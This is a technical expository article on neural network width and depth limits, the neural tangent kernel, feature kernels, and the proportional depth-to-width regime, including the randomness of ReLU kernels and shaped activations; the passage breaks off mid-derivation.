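# Neural networks whose depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio, and whether they keep learning representations

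## Width, depth and what it means for a network to learn representations

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. It works in stages called layers, each made up of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. The *width* n of a network is the number of neurons in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and the *depth* L is the number of hidden layers.

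Theorists often study large networks by letting the width n or the depth L go to infinity, because many random details then average out. If width goes to infinity at fixed depth, then under a common scaling of the weights, training no longer changes how the hidden layers represent the data. But if depth grows in proportion to width, small random effects from the layers add up, and the standard argument for a frozen representation no longer applies. Whether such a network learns representations depends on how representation learning is defined.

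### The network and its two kernels

In a fully connected network every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the layer before. For an input x, a list of n₀ numbers, the computation runs

h₁ = W₁x / √n₀

hₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁ φ(hₗ) / √n

f(x) = w · φ(h_L) / √n

Here each W is a table of weights, w is the list of output weights, and φ is the activation function, for example the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers φ(hₗ) are the activations of layer l. Every weight is initially drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing by √n keeps the signal from growing with n, since the sum of n terms with random signs has a typical size of about √n. Programmers more often leave out the division and draw the weights with variance 1/n. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning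 at Large & Infinite Width*, note that this "standard parametrization" has the same infinite-width limit if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The *feature kernel* of a layer records which inputs the layer treats as similar. For each pair of inputs it holds the inner product of their activations, divided by the width:

Φₗ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(hₗ,ᵢ(x)) φ(hₗ,ᵢ(x′))

If a layer of four neurons has activations (1, 0, 2, 1) on one image and (1, 1, 0, 1) on another, the entry for the pair is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

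A second kernel appears as soon as training starts. Suppose there are P training examples xₚ with targets yₚ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors f(xₚ) − yₚ. Gradient descent changes each weight θ by −η times the slope of the loss in θ, where η is the learning rate. By the chain rule that slope is the sum over examples of (f(xₚ) − yₚ) ∂f(xₚ)/∂θ. The output at any input x then changes, to first order in η, by the sum over all weights of ∂f(x)/∂θ times the change in θ:

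Δf(x) ≈ −η Σₚ Θ(x, xₚ) (f(xₚ) − yₚ), where Θ(x, x′) = Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ)

Θ is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. Its entry for x and xₚ measures how much a correction on example xₚ shifts the output at x.

The two kernels are related but distinct. As Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023) show in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, the NTK is a sum over layers, in which each term multiplies the feature kernel of one layer by a *gradient kernel* of the next:

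Θ = Φ_L + Σₗ Gₗ Φₗ₋₁

The sum runs over the hidden layers, Φ₀ is the inner product of the raw inputs divided by n₀, and Gₗ compares how sensitive the output is to each neuron of layer l on the two inputs. The NTK therefore depends on both the weights above a layer and the activations below it.

### Why width alone freezes the kernels

At the start of training, both kernels are random because the weights are random. Each entry of Φₗ is an average over the n neurons of layer l. Given the previous layer's activations, these neurons are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average converges to its expected value as n grows, with a typical error of order 1/√n. That is about 10% at a width of 100 and 1% at a width of 10,000. At fixed depth, only a fixed number of these errors can accumulate, and they all vanish as n grows. By the same argument, applied layer by layer, the NTK also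 becomes deterministic.

To see what training does, take one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(hᵢ(x))

The derivative of f with respect to wᵢ is φ(hᵢ)/√n, so one gradient step moves wᵢ by an amount of order 1/√n. The shift in hᵢ is proportional to wᵢ φ′(hᵢ)/√n, which has the same order. In deeper networks, the weights between hidden layers move even less, by order 1/n. The output still moves by an amount of order one, because the small changes all push it in the same direction. With 10,000 neurons, each activation moves by about 0.01 and contributes about 0.0001 to the output, and the 10,000 contributions add up to about 1.

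The feature kernel gets no such help from coordination. Let φ be the identity, so that the algebra is exact. One step then turns hᵢ(x) into hᵢ(x) + c(x)wᵢ, where c(x) is of order 1/√n and is the same for every neuron. Multiplying out, the feature kernel changes by

c(x) · mean(wᵢhᵢ(x′)) + c(x′) · mean(wᵢhᵢ(x)) + c(x)c(x′) · mean(wᵢ²)

At the start, wᵢ and hᵢ are independent with random signs, so the first two means are of order 1/√n. The third mean is about 1, so every term in the sum is of order 1/n.

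Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved that the NTK of a deep network changes during training at a rate of at most order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs had given only 1/√n, although experiments had pointed to 1/n. The theorem requires a smooth activation function and training inputs that are not too close to linearly dependent. It also treats the depth L as a constant and does not track how the bound worsens as layers are added, which matters when L grows with n.

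This is the *kernel regime*, also called lazy training. At infinite width, the NTK is deterministic and stays at its initial value, so the equation for Δf has fixed coefficients and training amounts to regression with a similarity table set at initialization. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) gives the lack of feature learning in this limit as one reason to study finite networks.

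Bahri and colleagues analyse a small model in which the 1/n is visible. It has one hidden layer, no nonlinearity, and a single training example with input 1 and target 0, so that f = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ and the NTK is a single number λ = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²), close to 2 at the start. Substituting one gradient step into these formulas gives

f → f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

With f = 1, λ = 2 and η = 0.1, the output falls by about 20% whatever the width. The kernel falls by 0.38/n, or 0.2% at a width of 100 and 0.002% at a width of 10,000.

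The same model breaks the rule when η lies between 2/λ and 4/λ. The factor 1 − ηλ is then below −1, so the output at first grows from step to step. Once the output reaches size √n, the term f²/n is no longer small, λ drops by an order-one amount, and training converges. Bahri and colleagues report the same pattern in realistic networks. So the kernel regime also requires a small enough learning rate, though leaving this regime takes a number of steps that grows like the logarithm of n.

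### The mean-field regime

A frozen kernel is a consequence of the scaling, and infinite width does not force it. Divide the output of the two-layer network by n instead of √n,

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)),

and raise the learning rate from η to ηn. The slope of f in each weight is now of order 1/n, the learning rate multiplies it by n, and so wᵢ and hᵢ move by order-one amounts in a single step. The calculation with the identity activation carries over, except that c(x) is now of order one. The first two terms still vanish as n grows, but the third leaves a change of c(x)c(x′) in the feature kernel.

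| | Kernel scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output divided by | √n | n |
| Learning rate | η | ηn |
| Output before training | order 1 | order 1/√n |
| Change in the output | order 1 | order 1 |
| Change in one hidden activation | order 1/√n | order 1 |
| Change in the feature kernel | order 1/n | order 1 |

With the smaller multiplier, the weights have to move further to produce the same change in the output. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks of any fixed depth with the *maximal update parametrization*, or µP. It sets the multipliers, initial variances and learning rate so that every layer's weights change as much as they can without the activations or the output growing without bound. For one hidden layer, µP reduces to the mean-field scaling, and *mean-field regime* here refers to both.

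In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) trained convolutional networks for a few epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. They started with a network of width 64 that behaves identically under the kernel scaling and µP, then widened it. Test loss rose with width under the kernel scaling and fell under µP. Since the architecture and data were the same, the difference comes from the scaling.

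Yang and Hu also proved a dichotomy for a broad family of scalings by powers of n. Any stable limit that changes the output either moves the feature kernel by an order-one amount or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem covers tanh and a smoothed ReLU, for a fixed number of training steps. It assumes fixed depth, so it does not settle what happens when L grows with n.

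### Three meanings of feature learning

Researchers use "feature learning" to mean at least three things, namely a change in the activations of individual neurons, in the feature kernel, or in the NTK. In the simplest examples at fixed depth, these changes tend to happen together, so they are easy to conflate.

Activations can change without changing the feature kernel. Suppose a layer of two neurons has activations (1, 2) on one input and (3, 1) on another, and training swaps the neurons, giving (2, 1) and (1, 3). Every activation has changed, but the inner product is still 5. Yang and Hu call this a rotation of the features and point out that it would not help the common kind of transfer learning, which keeps the hidden layers and fits a new linear output to them, because that fit depends only on the feature kernel. Their theorem rules out rotation without kernel change only in the limits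 they classify.

The feature kernel can also change while the NTK stays fixed. In a two-layer linear network with mean-field scaling where only the first layer is trained, the activations and the feature kernel change by order-one amounts, but the NTK of the trained weights depends only on the inputs and the frozen output weights. Yang and Hu give this network as an example that learns features and is in the kernel regime at once, and their dichotomy excludes it by requiring a nonlinear activation. Conversely, changing only the output weights alters the gradient kernels, and therefore the NTK over all weights, but leaves every hidden activation unchanged.

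The feature kernel is the closest of the three to the ordinary meaning of "representation", because it describes how a layer arranges the data. In this stricter sense, *representation learning* is a change in the feature kernel that is caused by training on the data and does not vanish as the network grows. Findings about the NTK or single activations are only indirect evidence about representation learning.

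None of the three shows that the learned features are useful. Yang and Hu construct scalings in which the hidden features move by an order-one amount while the output stays at its initial value, so the movement does not help with the task. A kernel might also shift to fit accidental patterns in the training set. Usefulness has to be tested separately, as Yang and Hu did with Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from text. Their infinitely wide feature-learning network beat the NTK baseline, whose word vectors remained essentially random, on word-analogy questions.

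### The order of the limits

Bahri and colleagues compute the average fourth power of a neuron's signal in a deep linear network with random weights. It exceeds the value for a Gaussian signal by the factor

(1 + 2/n)ᴸ

A factor of 1 means no departure from the Gaussian value, and a larger factor means that extreme signals are more common. The factor is 1.00002 for a network with a width of a million and a depth of 10, about 10⁷⁹ for a width of 10 and a depth of 1,000, and 7.37 when both are 1,000. Its limit for large networks depends on how width and depth grow. The limit is 1 if width goes to infinity first, infinity if depth does, and e² ≈ 7.39 if the two stay equal.

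There are four ways to take the limit, which Hayou (2023) sets out in *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks*:

- Width first, then depth. Much of the classical theory of deep networks at initialization works this way.
- Depth first, at a fixed width, and then width.
- Both together with L/n held at a fixed positive number. This is the *proportional limit*. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over the layers takes the place of L/n.
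- Both together at any relative rate, with the sole condition that the smaller of n and L goes to infinity.

Hayou calls it weak commutativity when the first two agree. Strong commutativity requires a single answer in the fourth, and therefore the same answer along every path. Weak commutativity doesn't guarantee anything about the proportional limit. For example, nL/(n² + L²) goes to 0 whichever variable goes to infinity first, but equals 1/2 whenever n = L.

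Whether the order of the limits matters depends on the architecture. Hayou shows that the limits do not generally commute in plain fully connected networks. In residual networks, where each block adds its output to a running signal, it depends on how the blocks are scaled. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) describes one type of residual network whose output is log-normal in the joint limit but normal when width goes to infinity first. But when the blocks are scaled by 1/√L, the order makes no difference at initialization. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) extends this result to training for linear networks.

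In plain networks, each layer adds an independent random error with variance of order 1/n, so the total variance over L layers is of order L/n. According to Bahri and colleagues, the change in the NTK after one gradient step grows with the same ratio, so the kernel regime corresponds to L/n going to zero. Huang and Yau's bound of order 1/n is the fixed-depth case of this. At a fixed positive ratio, neither the random error nor the change in the NTK has to disappear, and in a ReLU network the NTK stays random even at infinite size. That randomness alone is not representation learning, since it is present before training.

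## A random ReLU network whose kernel stays random and moves at the first step

The simplest network whose depth can grow with its width is a linear one, with φ(h) = h and random weights. For a single input x, its feature kernel has one entry per layer, the average squared signal qₗ = |hₗ|²/n, where |hₗ|² is the sum of the squared entries of hₗ. At a fixed depth-to-width ratio L/n, qₗ stays random however large the network becomes. The same mechanism makes the NTK of a ReLU network random.

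### A product of chi-squared variables

Each neuron of layer l+1 is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by the signals of layer l. Given those signals, it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance qₗ, and the n neurons are independent. Their average square is therefore qₗ times the average of n squared standard Gaussians. The sum of n such squares is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom, written χ²ₙ. With q₀ = |x|²/n₀, the signal after L layers is

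q_L = q₀ · (χ²ₙ/n) · (χ²ₙ/n) ⋯ (χ²ₙ/n), with L independent factors.

Each factor has mean 1 and variance 2/n, because the square of a standard Gaussian has variance 2. Write a factor as 1 + ε. Since ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2, its logarithm has a mean of about −1/n and a variance of about 2/n. The logarithm of the product is a sum of L such terms, so by the central limit theorem

ln(q_L/q₀) → a Gaussian with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n.

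A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian is called log-normal. The mean of q_L is exactly q₀ at any depth, but the median is lower. When L = n, the median is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times q₀, and only about 24% of random networks have a q_L above the mean. The mean of (q_L/q₀)² is e^(2L/n), which is the limit of the factor (1 + 2/n)ᴸ that Bahri and colleagues found for the fourth power of a neuron's signal.

Taking the limits one after the other again gives something else. With width first, q_L = q₀ with certainty. With depth first, the logarithm drifts down by about 1/n per layer without end, and the signal dies out. At a width of 100, the typical signal after 1,000 layers is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, of its initial value. The mean is still q₀, because a tiny share of networks have enormous signals. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*,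 use this example to show that the two limits do not commute. (They print the fixed-width limit of the logarithm as plus infinity. It should be minus infinity, since ln(χ²ₙ/n) has a negative mean.)

### ReLU raises the factor from 2 to 5

ReLU removes half of the squared signal on average, so the weights need variance 2/n instead of 1/n to keep its mean constant. This weight variance is called the *critical initialization*. Each layer then multiplies the squared signal by 2/n times the sum of φ(U)² over n standard Gaussians U. Since φ(U)² equals U² half the time and is otherwise zero, it has mean 1/2, mean square 3/2 and variance 5/4. Doubling it quadruples the variance to 5, so each layer's factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n. Over L layers, the log of the squared signal has variance 5L/n. The extra randomness comes from which neurons happen to be active.

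Hanin and Nica proved a general version. In their model each neuron stays open with probability p, independently of the others, and the log-variance is

(3/p − 1) · (the sum of 1/width over the layers),

plus a correction from the first layer that vanishes as the width grows. Setting p = 1 gives the linear network's 2, and p = 1/2 gives the 5 of ReLU. The weights need not be Gaussian. Any distribution will do if it is symmetric about zero, has finite moments and gives no single value a positive probability. The distance to the log-normal law shrinks with the sum of 1/width², which is L/n² for equal widths and so goes to zero in the proportional limit. The theorem covers one fixed input vector and leaves open how the signals of several inputs vary together.

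Hanin and Nica were motivated by the exploding and vanishing gradient problem, in which gradients become so large or so small that a training step is useless. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the last layer with respect to the input are a product of weight matrices, with the slopes of the ReLUs in between. Each slope is 0 or 1 and depends on the weights, so the factors are not obviously independent. To handle this, Hanin and Nica flipped the signs of the weights at random, which leaves the distribution of the network unchanged. The flips show that the squared length of the derivatives has the same distribution as if every slope were an independent coin toss. Gradients therefore follow the same log-normal law, with log-variance 5L/n.

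So critical initialization fixes the mean size of the gradients but not their spread. The standard deviation of the logarithm is √(5L/n), so one standard deviation is a factor of about 2 in either direction for 10 layers of width 100, and about 9 when depth equals width. Narrow layers contribute most of the spread, since a single layer of width 50 adds as much log-variance as ten layers of width 500.

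### The NTK at initialization

A year later the same two authors turned to the NTK of a ReLU network at critical initialization. The network in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* also has biases, which are constants added to each neuron's input. They start at zero but change in training, so they contribute to the NTK. For a single input the mean is

E[Θ(x, x)] = L · (1/2 + |x|²/n₀),

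where the 1/2 comes from the biases and the rest from the weights. (L here counts the output layer as well, which makes no difference in the limit.) The paper's first theorem concerns the ratio of the mean square to the squared mean, or *dispersion*. It equals 1 for a deterministic kernel, and for equal widths

E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≍ exp(5L/n).

The sign ≍ means that the left side lies between two constant multiples of the right side, where the constants do not depend on n or L.

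In the proof, the network's output is written as a sum over paths. A path starts at one coordinate of the input, passes through one neuron in each layer and ends at the output. If all its neurons are active, it contributes the input coordinate times the product of the weights along it. Otherwise it contributes nothing. Differentiating with respect to a weight keeps only the paths that use that weight. The NTK is a sum of squared derivatives, so the part that comes from the weights is a sum over pairs of paths that share a weight. The square of that part is a sum over sets of four paths.

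Most of these terms average to zero because the weights are symmetric about zero. A term has a nonzero average only if every weight in it appears an even number of times. For the mean, the two paths must therefore be identical, which gives the simple formula above. For the mean square, the four paths must travel in two pairs. In each layer, the pairs meet at the same neuron with probability 1/n. A meeting multiplies the term by 3 because the four paths can leave in three pairings, and by another 2 because only one neuron has to be active instead of two. The average factor per layer is therefore 1 + (6 − 1)/n, and L layers give (1 + 5/n)ᴸ ≈ exp(5L/n). In a linear network the factor of 2 is absent, so the average factor per layer is the earlier 1 + 2/n.

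The unspecified constants matter when L/n is small. The dispersion is always at least 1, so a lower bound such as 0.5 · exp(5L/n) is uninformative until L/n exceeds about 0.14. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the NTK is random when L/n is below some unknown threshold. Proving that it is random at every positive ratio requires an exact formula.

### Exact values in three phases

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, computed the dispersion exactly in the proportional limit. They also let the weight variance depart from its critical value. Call the variance σ²/n and let a = σ²/2, the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared signal on average. Following work by Poole and colleagues from 2016, they distinguish three phases:

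- the *ordered phase*, a < 1, in which gradients shrink with depth;
- the *edge of chaos*, a = 1, which is critical initialization;
- the *chaotic phase*, a > 1, in which gradients grow with depth.

For a single input, each term in the layer-by-layer sum for the NTK is a squared incoming signal times a squared returning gradient, so the NTK's mean square is a sum over pairs of layers. Outside the layers between a pair, both terms contain the same random factor, either forward or backward, and its square contributes 1 + 5/n per layer. Between the pair, one term has the forward factor and the other has the backward factor. These two factors are almost independent, because they share only the pattern of active neurons, so each layer contributes just 1 + 1/n. Infinite-width calculations usually treat forward signals and gradients as independent, which would drop this 1/n, but over a number of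 layers proportional to n it adds up to a finite effect.

If the layers of a pair are a distance D apart, their contribution is exp(5L/n − 4D/n). Averaging over all pairs, with r = L/n, gives the dispersion in the chaotic phase:

e^(5r)/(2r) · [1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/(4r)]

At the edge of chaos the biases matter too, and the result depends on the ratio α = n₀/n of input dimension to width. For an input of length 1 it is

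(1 + α)⁻² · [e^(5r) · (1/(2r) + (2α² − 8α)/(25r²)) + (e^r − e^(5r)) · (1 − 4α)/(8r²) + (2α/(5r)) · ((4 − α)/(5r) − 1 − α)],

which reduces to the chaotic formula when the input dimension is small compared with the width. In the ordered phase the dispersion is 1.

| L/n | Ordered | Critical, n₀ = n | Critical, n₀ much smaller than n | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
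| 0.1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 56 | 56 |

To test the formulas, Seleznova and Kutyniok sampled 500 random networks for each combination of depth, weight variance and width, with widths of 100, 200 and 500. The formulas agreed well with the samples when the networks were deep and wide enough.

With a small input dimension, the standard deviation of the NTK is at least as large as its mean only when L/n is above about 0.19. It is 67% of the mean at L/n = 0.1 and 19% at 0.01. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* is therefore wrong to remark that the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean whenever L/n stays away from zero. Its qualitative conclusion is still right, because the dispersion exceeds 1 at every positive ratio.

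The kernel is deterministic in the ordered phase only because of the biases. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases just rescales its output, so the weight part of the NTK has the same dispersion in all three phases. But in the ordered phase this part shrinks like L·aᴸ, while the bias part tends to 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a), where each successive term comes from one layer further from the output. For a = 1/2, the last ten layers contribute 99.9% of the total. The kernel therefore behaves like that of a shallow network, in which too few random errors accumulate to matter. At finite width there is no sharp boundary, and networks still show substantial randomness when a is just below 1.

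This kernel also distinguishes poorly between inputs because its entries are nearly equal. In Seleznova and Kutyniok's experiments, the average NTK entry for two different inputs quickly approached the entry for an input with itself as ordered networks got deeper.

### The first gradient step

A random NTK could still stay fixed during training. The second theorem in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* gives, up to constants, the mean change in Θ(x, x) after one step of gradient descent on a single example x with squared loss, to first order in the step size η.

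The update again involves four paths, but now the second path must share one weight with the first path and another weight, in a different layer, with the third. It must switch its pairing between these two layers, which it can do only where the doubled paths meet. They meet at each layer in between with probability 1/n. There are about L³/6 ways to choose two layers and a meeting point between them, so the mean update is of order ηL³/n, while the mean kernel is of order L. At fixed depth the relative change vanishes like 1/n, consistent with Huang and Yau's bound. At a fixed ratio of depth to width it need not vanish, but the result depends on how the input and step size are scaled.

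In the paper's summary, the relative change is of order

(L²/(n·n₀)) · exp(5L/n).

The factor 1/n₀ looks as if the effect disappears for high-dimensional data, but it reflects a choice of units. Let s = |x|²/n₀ be the average squared input coordinate. The general formula contains a term proportional to s² from the weights and a term proportional to s from weights and biases together. As long as L/n stays bounded, the sums in both terms are of order L³/n, so that

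mean update ≍ η · (s² + s) · (L³/n) · exp(5L/n), and mean kernel = L · (s + 1/2).

Dividing the first by the second, and using the fact that (s + 1)/(s + 1/2) always lies between 1 and 2, gives a relative change of order

η · s · (L²/n) · exp(5L/n).

The summary formula corresponds to η = 1 and an input of length 1, for which s = 1/n₀. Each coordinate is then tiny, and almost the whole kernel comes from the biases. If the coordinates are of order one instead, as in normalized image data, then |x|² = n₀ and s = 1. The mean kernel is now 3L/2. Since the output moves by η times the kernel times the error, the step size has to shrink like 1/L to keep this movement of order one. With η = 1/L the relative change is of order

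(L/n) · exp(5L/n),

and the input dimension has dropped out. Up to constants this is 0.01 at L/n = 0.01 and 0.16 at L/n = 0.1. At L/n = 1 it is 148, which no real network can show. The mean update is negative (the theorem states only its size), and a sum of squares cannot fall by 148 times its own value. At that ratio a step of 1/L is too large for the first-order formula.

Seleznova and Kutyniok extended the analysis to the other two phases. In the chaotic phase, the relative change tends to infinity for any constant step size, because the update grows like a²ᴸ and the kernel only like L·aᴸ. Avoiding this requires a step size of order a⁻ᴸ, which is about 0.00007 for 100 layers and σ² = 2.2, 10% above the critical value. In the ordered phase, the relative change tends to zero, because the update is at most of order L²a²ᴸ and the kernel has a finite limit. The kernel regime can therefore hold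 at a fixed ratio L/n, but of the three phases only in the ordered one, where the NTK hardly distinguishes between inputs.

A standard rescaling shows that the NTK can be random at initialization yet frozen during training. Multiplying the output by a constant c and dividing the loss by c² leaves the NTK's dispersion unchanged but reduces its relative change in the first step by a factor of c², so a large enough c freezes it. In the chaotic phase, c would have to grow exponentially with depth.

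### From a moving NTK to learned representations

The 2019 abstract concludes that deep and wide ReLU networks can learn "data-dependent features". The theorem behind it covers only one input, one training step and an average over initializations, and each restriction weakens the inference.

The average removes the label. For a single network, the first-order change is

ΔΘ(x, x) = −2η · (f(x) − y) · Q,

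where Q depends on the weights and the input but not on the target y. Flipping the signs of all output weights flips the sign of Q, so Q averages to zero and y drops out. What remains is −2η times the mean of f(x)·Q, which is the same for every target. It describes how the NTK shrinks, on average, as training corrects the network's random initial output. A mean update that is the same whatever the label cannot show that the kernel adapts to the task.

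The theorem implies that the label still matters in each individual network. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of f(x)·Q is at most the product of the root mean squares of f(x) and Q. When |x|² = n₀, the root mean square of f(x) is 1, so the root mean square of Q is at least the mean of f(x)·Q. A target of size one therefore shifts a single network's NTK by a root-mean-square amount at least as large as the average update, in a direction that depends on the initialization.

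When L/n is large, the average NTK and update are far from typical. Each layer's term in the NTK is a product of random factors with a log-variance of about 5L/n, and the update is roughly the square of such a term. The square of a log-normal variable with mean 1 and log-variance 5 has a mean of e⁵ ≈ 148 but a median of e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007. So when L = n, the exponential growth in both theorems comes from a few extreme initializations, and most networks have far smaller kernels and updates. At L/n = 0.1, the mean is 1.65 and the median is 0.61, so the mean is a fair guide to a typical network.

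The restriction to one input is more serious. If training multiplied the whole NTK by a constant, the effect would be the same as changing the learning rate. A new representation requires some pairs of inputs to become more similar relative to others, and the single entry Θ(x, x) does not measure this.

The path argument shows that the first step also moves the feature kernel of a linear network, which a moving NTK does not by itself guarantee. When the step changes the entry Φₗ(x, x) through the weights of layer k, the paths must again change partners, this time somewhere between layers k and l. To leading order, the mean change is −2η(l − k + 1)/n for |x|² = n₀. Summing over all k up to l gives −ηl(l + 1)/n, which is about −L/n in the last layer with η = 1/L. The feature kernel therefore moves by the same order as the NTK, and at a fixed ratio the change does not vanish. This formally counts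 as representation learning in the strict sense. But the mean change is again independent of the label, and it concerns the size of one signal, not the arrangement of several.

Seleznova and Kutyniok studied pairs of inputs and longer training with experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to train ReLU networks with 20 layers of width 300, so that L/n ≈ 0.07. They initialized one network in each phase, with σ² equal to 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2. At several points during 3,000 passes through the data, they computed the NTK for 100 images, ten of each digit.

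Before training, the largest entries of the NTK matrix were on the diagonal, and the others showed no pattern related to the labels. During training, blocks of larger values appeared for pairs of images of the same digit, with the fastest changes early on. The authors suggest that a wider gap between same-digit and different-digit entries may be associated with better performance. The NTK changed appreciably even in the ordered network, where their theorem predicts no change in the limit. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only one plain gradient step.

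In these experiments the kernel reorganizes around the labels, which the theorems do not show. But the experiments do not show that depth relative to width is the cause, because all three networks had the same ratio, and a finite network can drift out of the kernel regime over thousands of passes through the data even when L/n is tiny. To isolate the ratio's effect, one would have to increase depth and width together and check whether the block structure persists.

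Networks with a large L/n are also hard to train. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* warns that gradient-based training of fully connected ReLU networks is numerically unstable unless L/n is fairly small. Its evidence includes the 2018 theorem on gradients, which describes only the start of training. One difficulty is choosing a step size. In the small model of Bahri and colleagues, the output grows at first if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the NTK. When L = n and the input dimension is small, the standard deviation of the NTK is more than seven times its mean, so a step size that is safe for the largest kernels is far too small for a typical network.

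For this reason the paper conjectures a "weak feature learning" regime, in which depth and width are both large and L/n is small but not zero. Such a network would be stable enough to train, and its random kernel would still respond to the data. By the formulas above, at L/n = 0.1 the NTK varies between initializations by up to about two thirds of its mean, and the first step changes it by on the order of 16%. The paper proves nothing about later steps and leaves the distribution of the kernel's path through training as an open problem.

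## Shaped networks and the feature kernel as a random process over depth

With two or more inputs, the feature kernel also measures how similar a layer's activations are for different inputs. An ordinary ReLU network loses this information in the proportional limit, because the activations for all inputs end up pointing in the same direction. A small change to the activation function, called *shaping*, prevents this. The kernel of a shaped network has a random limit that changes continuously with depth and follows a single equation.

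That equation describes untrained networks, so the kernel's randomness does not show that the network learns features. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) states that feature learning occurs in this limit, but it cites the 2019 theorem, which covers one input and one gradient step.

### Why a deep ReLU network makes all inputs look alike

The natural measure of similarity is the correlation

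ρ = Φ(x, x′) / √(Φ(x, x) Φ(x′, x′)),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors. At infinite width, one ReLU layer turns ρ into

ρ + (√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ)/π.

The added term is positive whenever ρ is below 1. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activation vectors of any two inputs lie in the same orthant, and each layer reduces the angle between them. A correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.48 after one layer, 0.60 after two and 0.88 after ten. After 150 layers it is within 0.002 of 1.

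In the proportional limit the number of layers goes to infinity, so the correlation ρ jumps to 1 at the very start and stays there. Inputs of equal length then all produce the same output. Li and colleagues simulated 8,192 ReLU networks with a width and depth of 150 and found that the median correlation approached 1 even faster than the infinite-width formula predicts. They attribute this to the random errors that finite width introduces. These errors shrink as ρ approaches 1, so a network whose correlation lands close to 1 by chance tends to stay there.

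### Shaping the activation function

Shaping makes the activation function closer to linear as the network grows. Martens and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and Zhang, Botev and Martens extended it in 2022. Both groups adjusted the activation numerically until the estimated output correlation met a target. According to Li and colleagues, this made deep networks without normalization layers (which rescale the activations) train much faster, even standard image-recognition networks on the large ImageNet dataset. But the estimates came from infinite-width formulas, and the numerical search did not show how the shape should depend on width and depth.

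Li, Nica and Roy found the rule. For a leaky ReLU, which has slope s₊ for positive numbers and s₋ for negative ones, it is

s₊ = 1 + c₊/√n and s₋ = 1 + c₋/√n, with constants c₊ and c₋.

With c₊ = 0 and c₋ = −1, the slope for negative inputs is 0.9 at width 100 and 0.99 at width 10,000.

To see where the square root comes from, split the function into a linear part and an absolute value:

φ(x) = ½(s₊ + s₋) x + ½(s₊ − s₋) |x|

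The linear part leaves the correlation unchanged on average. The cross terms between the two parts average to zero, since flipping the signs of a layer's weights flips the sign of x but not of |x|. What remains is the product of two absolute values, which is proportional to the square of the difference in slopes. The exact infinite-width update is

ρ → ρ + [(s₊ − s₋)²/(s₊² + s₋²)] · (√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ)/π.

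Slopes of 1 and 0 give back the ReLU formula. With shaped slopes the squared difference is (c₊ − c₋)²/n, so to leading order a layer shifts the correlation by ν(ρ)/n, where

ν(ρ) = [(c₊ − c₋)²/(2π)] · (√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ).

These shifts all have the same sign and add up to order L/n. The random error in each layer is larger, of order 1/√n, but its sign varies, so over L layers the errors add up to only order √(L/n). When L/n is fixed, therefore, neither total vanishes or diverges as the network grows.

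### Layers as steps in time

An ordinary differential equation, dX = b(X) dt, states that X moves by b(X) dt in a short time dt. A *stochastic differential equation*, or SDE, adds a random kick:

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dB

Here dB is a fresh Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance dt, b is the *drift*, and σ sets the size of the kicks. To simulate the equation on a computer, one takes small steps. With a step of 1/n, the rule is

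Xₗ₊₁ = Xₗ + b(Xₗ)/n + σ(Xₗ) ξₗ/√n,

where the ξₗ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The kernel of a deep network obeys a rule of this form. Each layer is a time step of 1/n, and L layers take a total time of L/n. The lecture notes *Proportional Scaling Limit* describe shaping in these terms: it weakens an iteration that rushes to its fixed point, ρ = 1, into a sequence of small steps.

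The simplest case is a linear network with one input, which Li, in *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, works through. As before, each layer multiplies Φ(x, x) by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n, so

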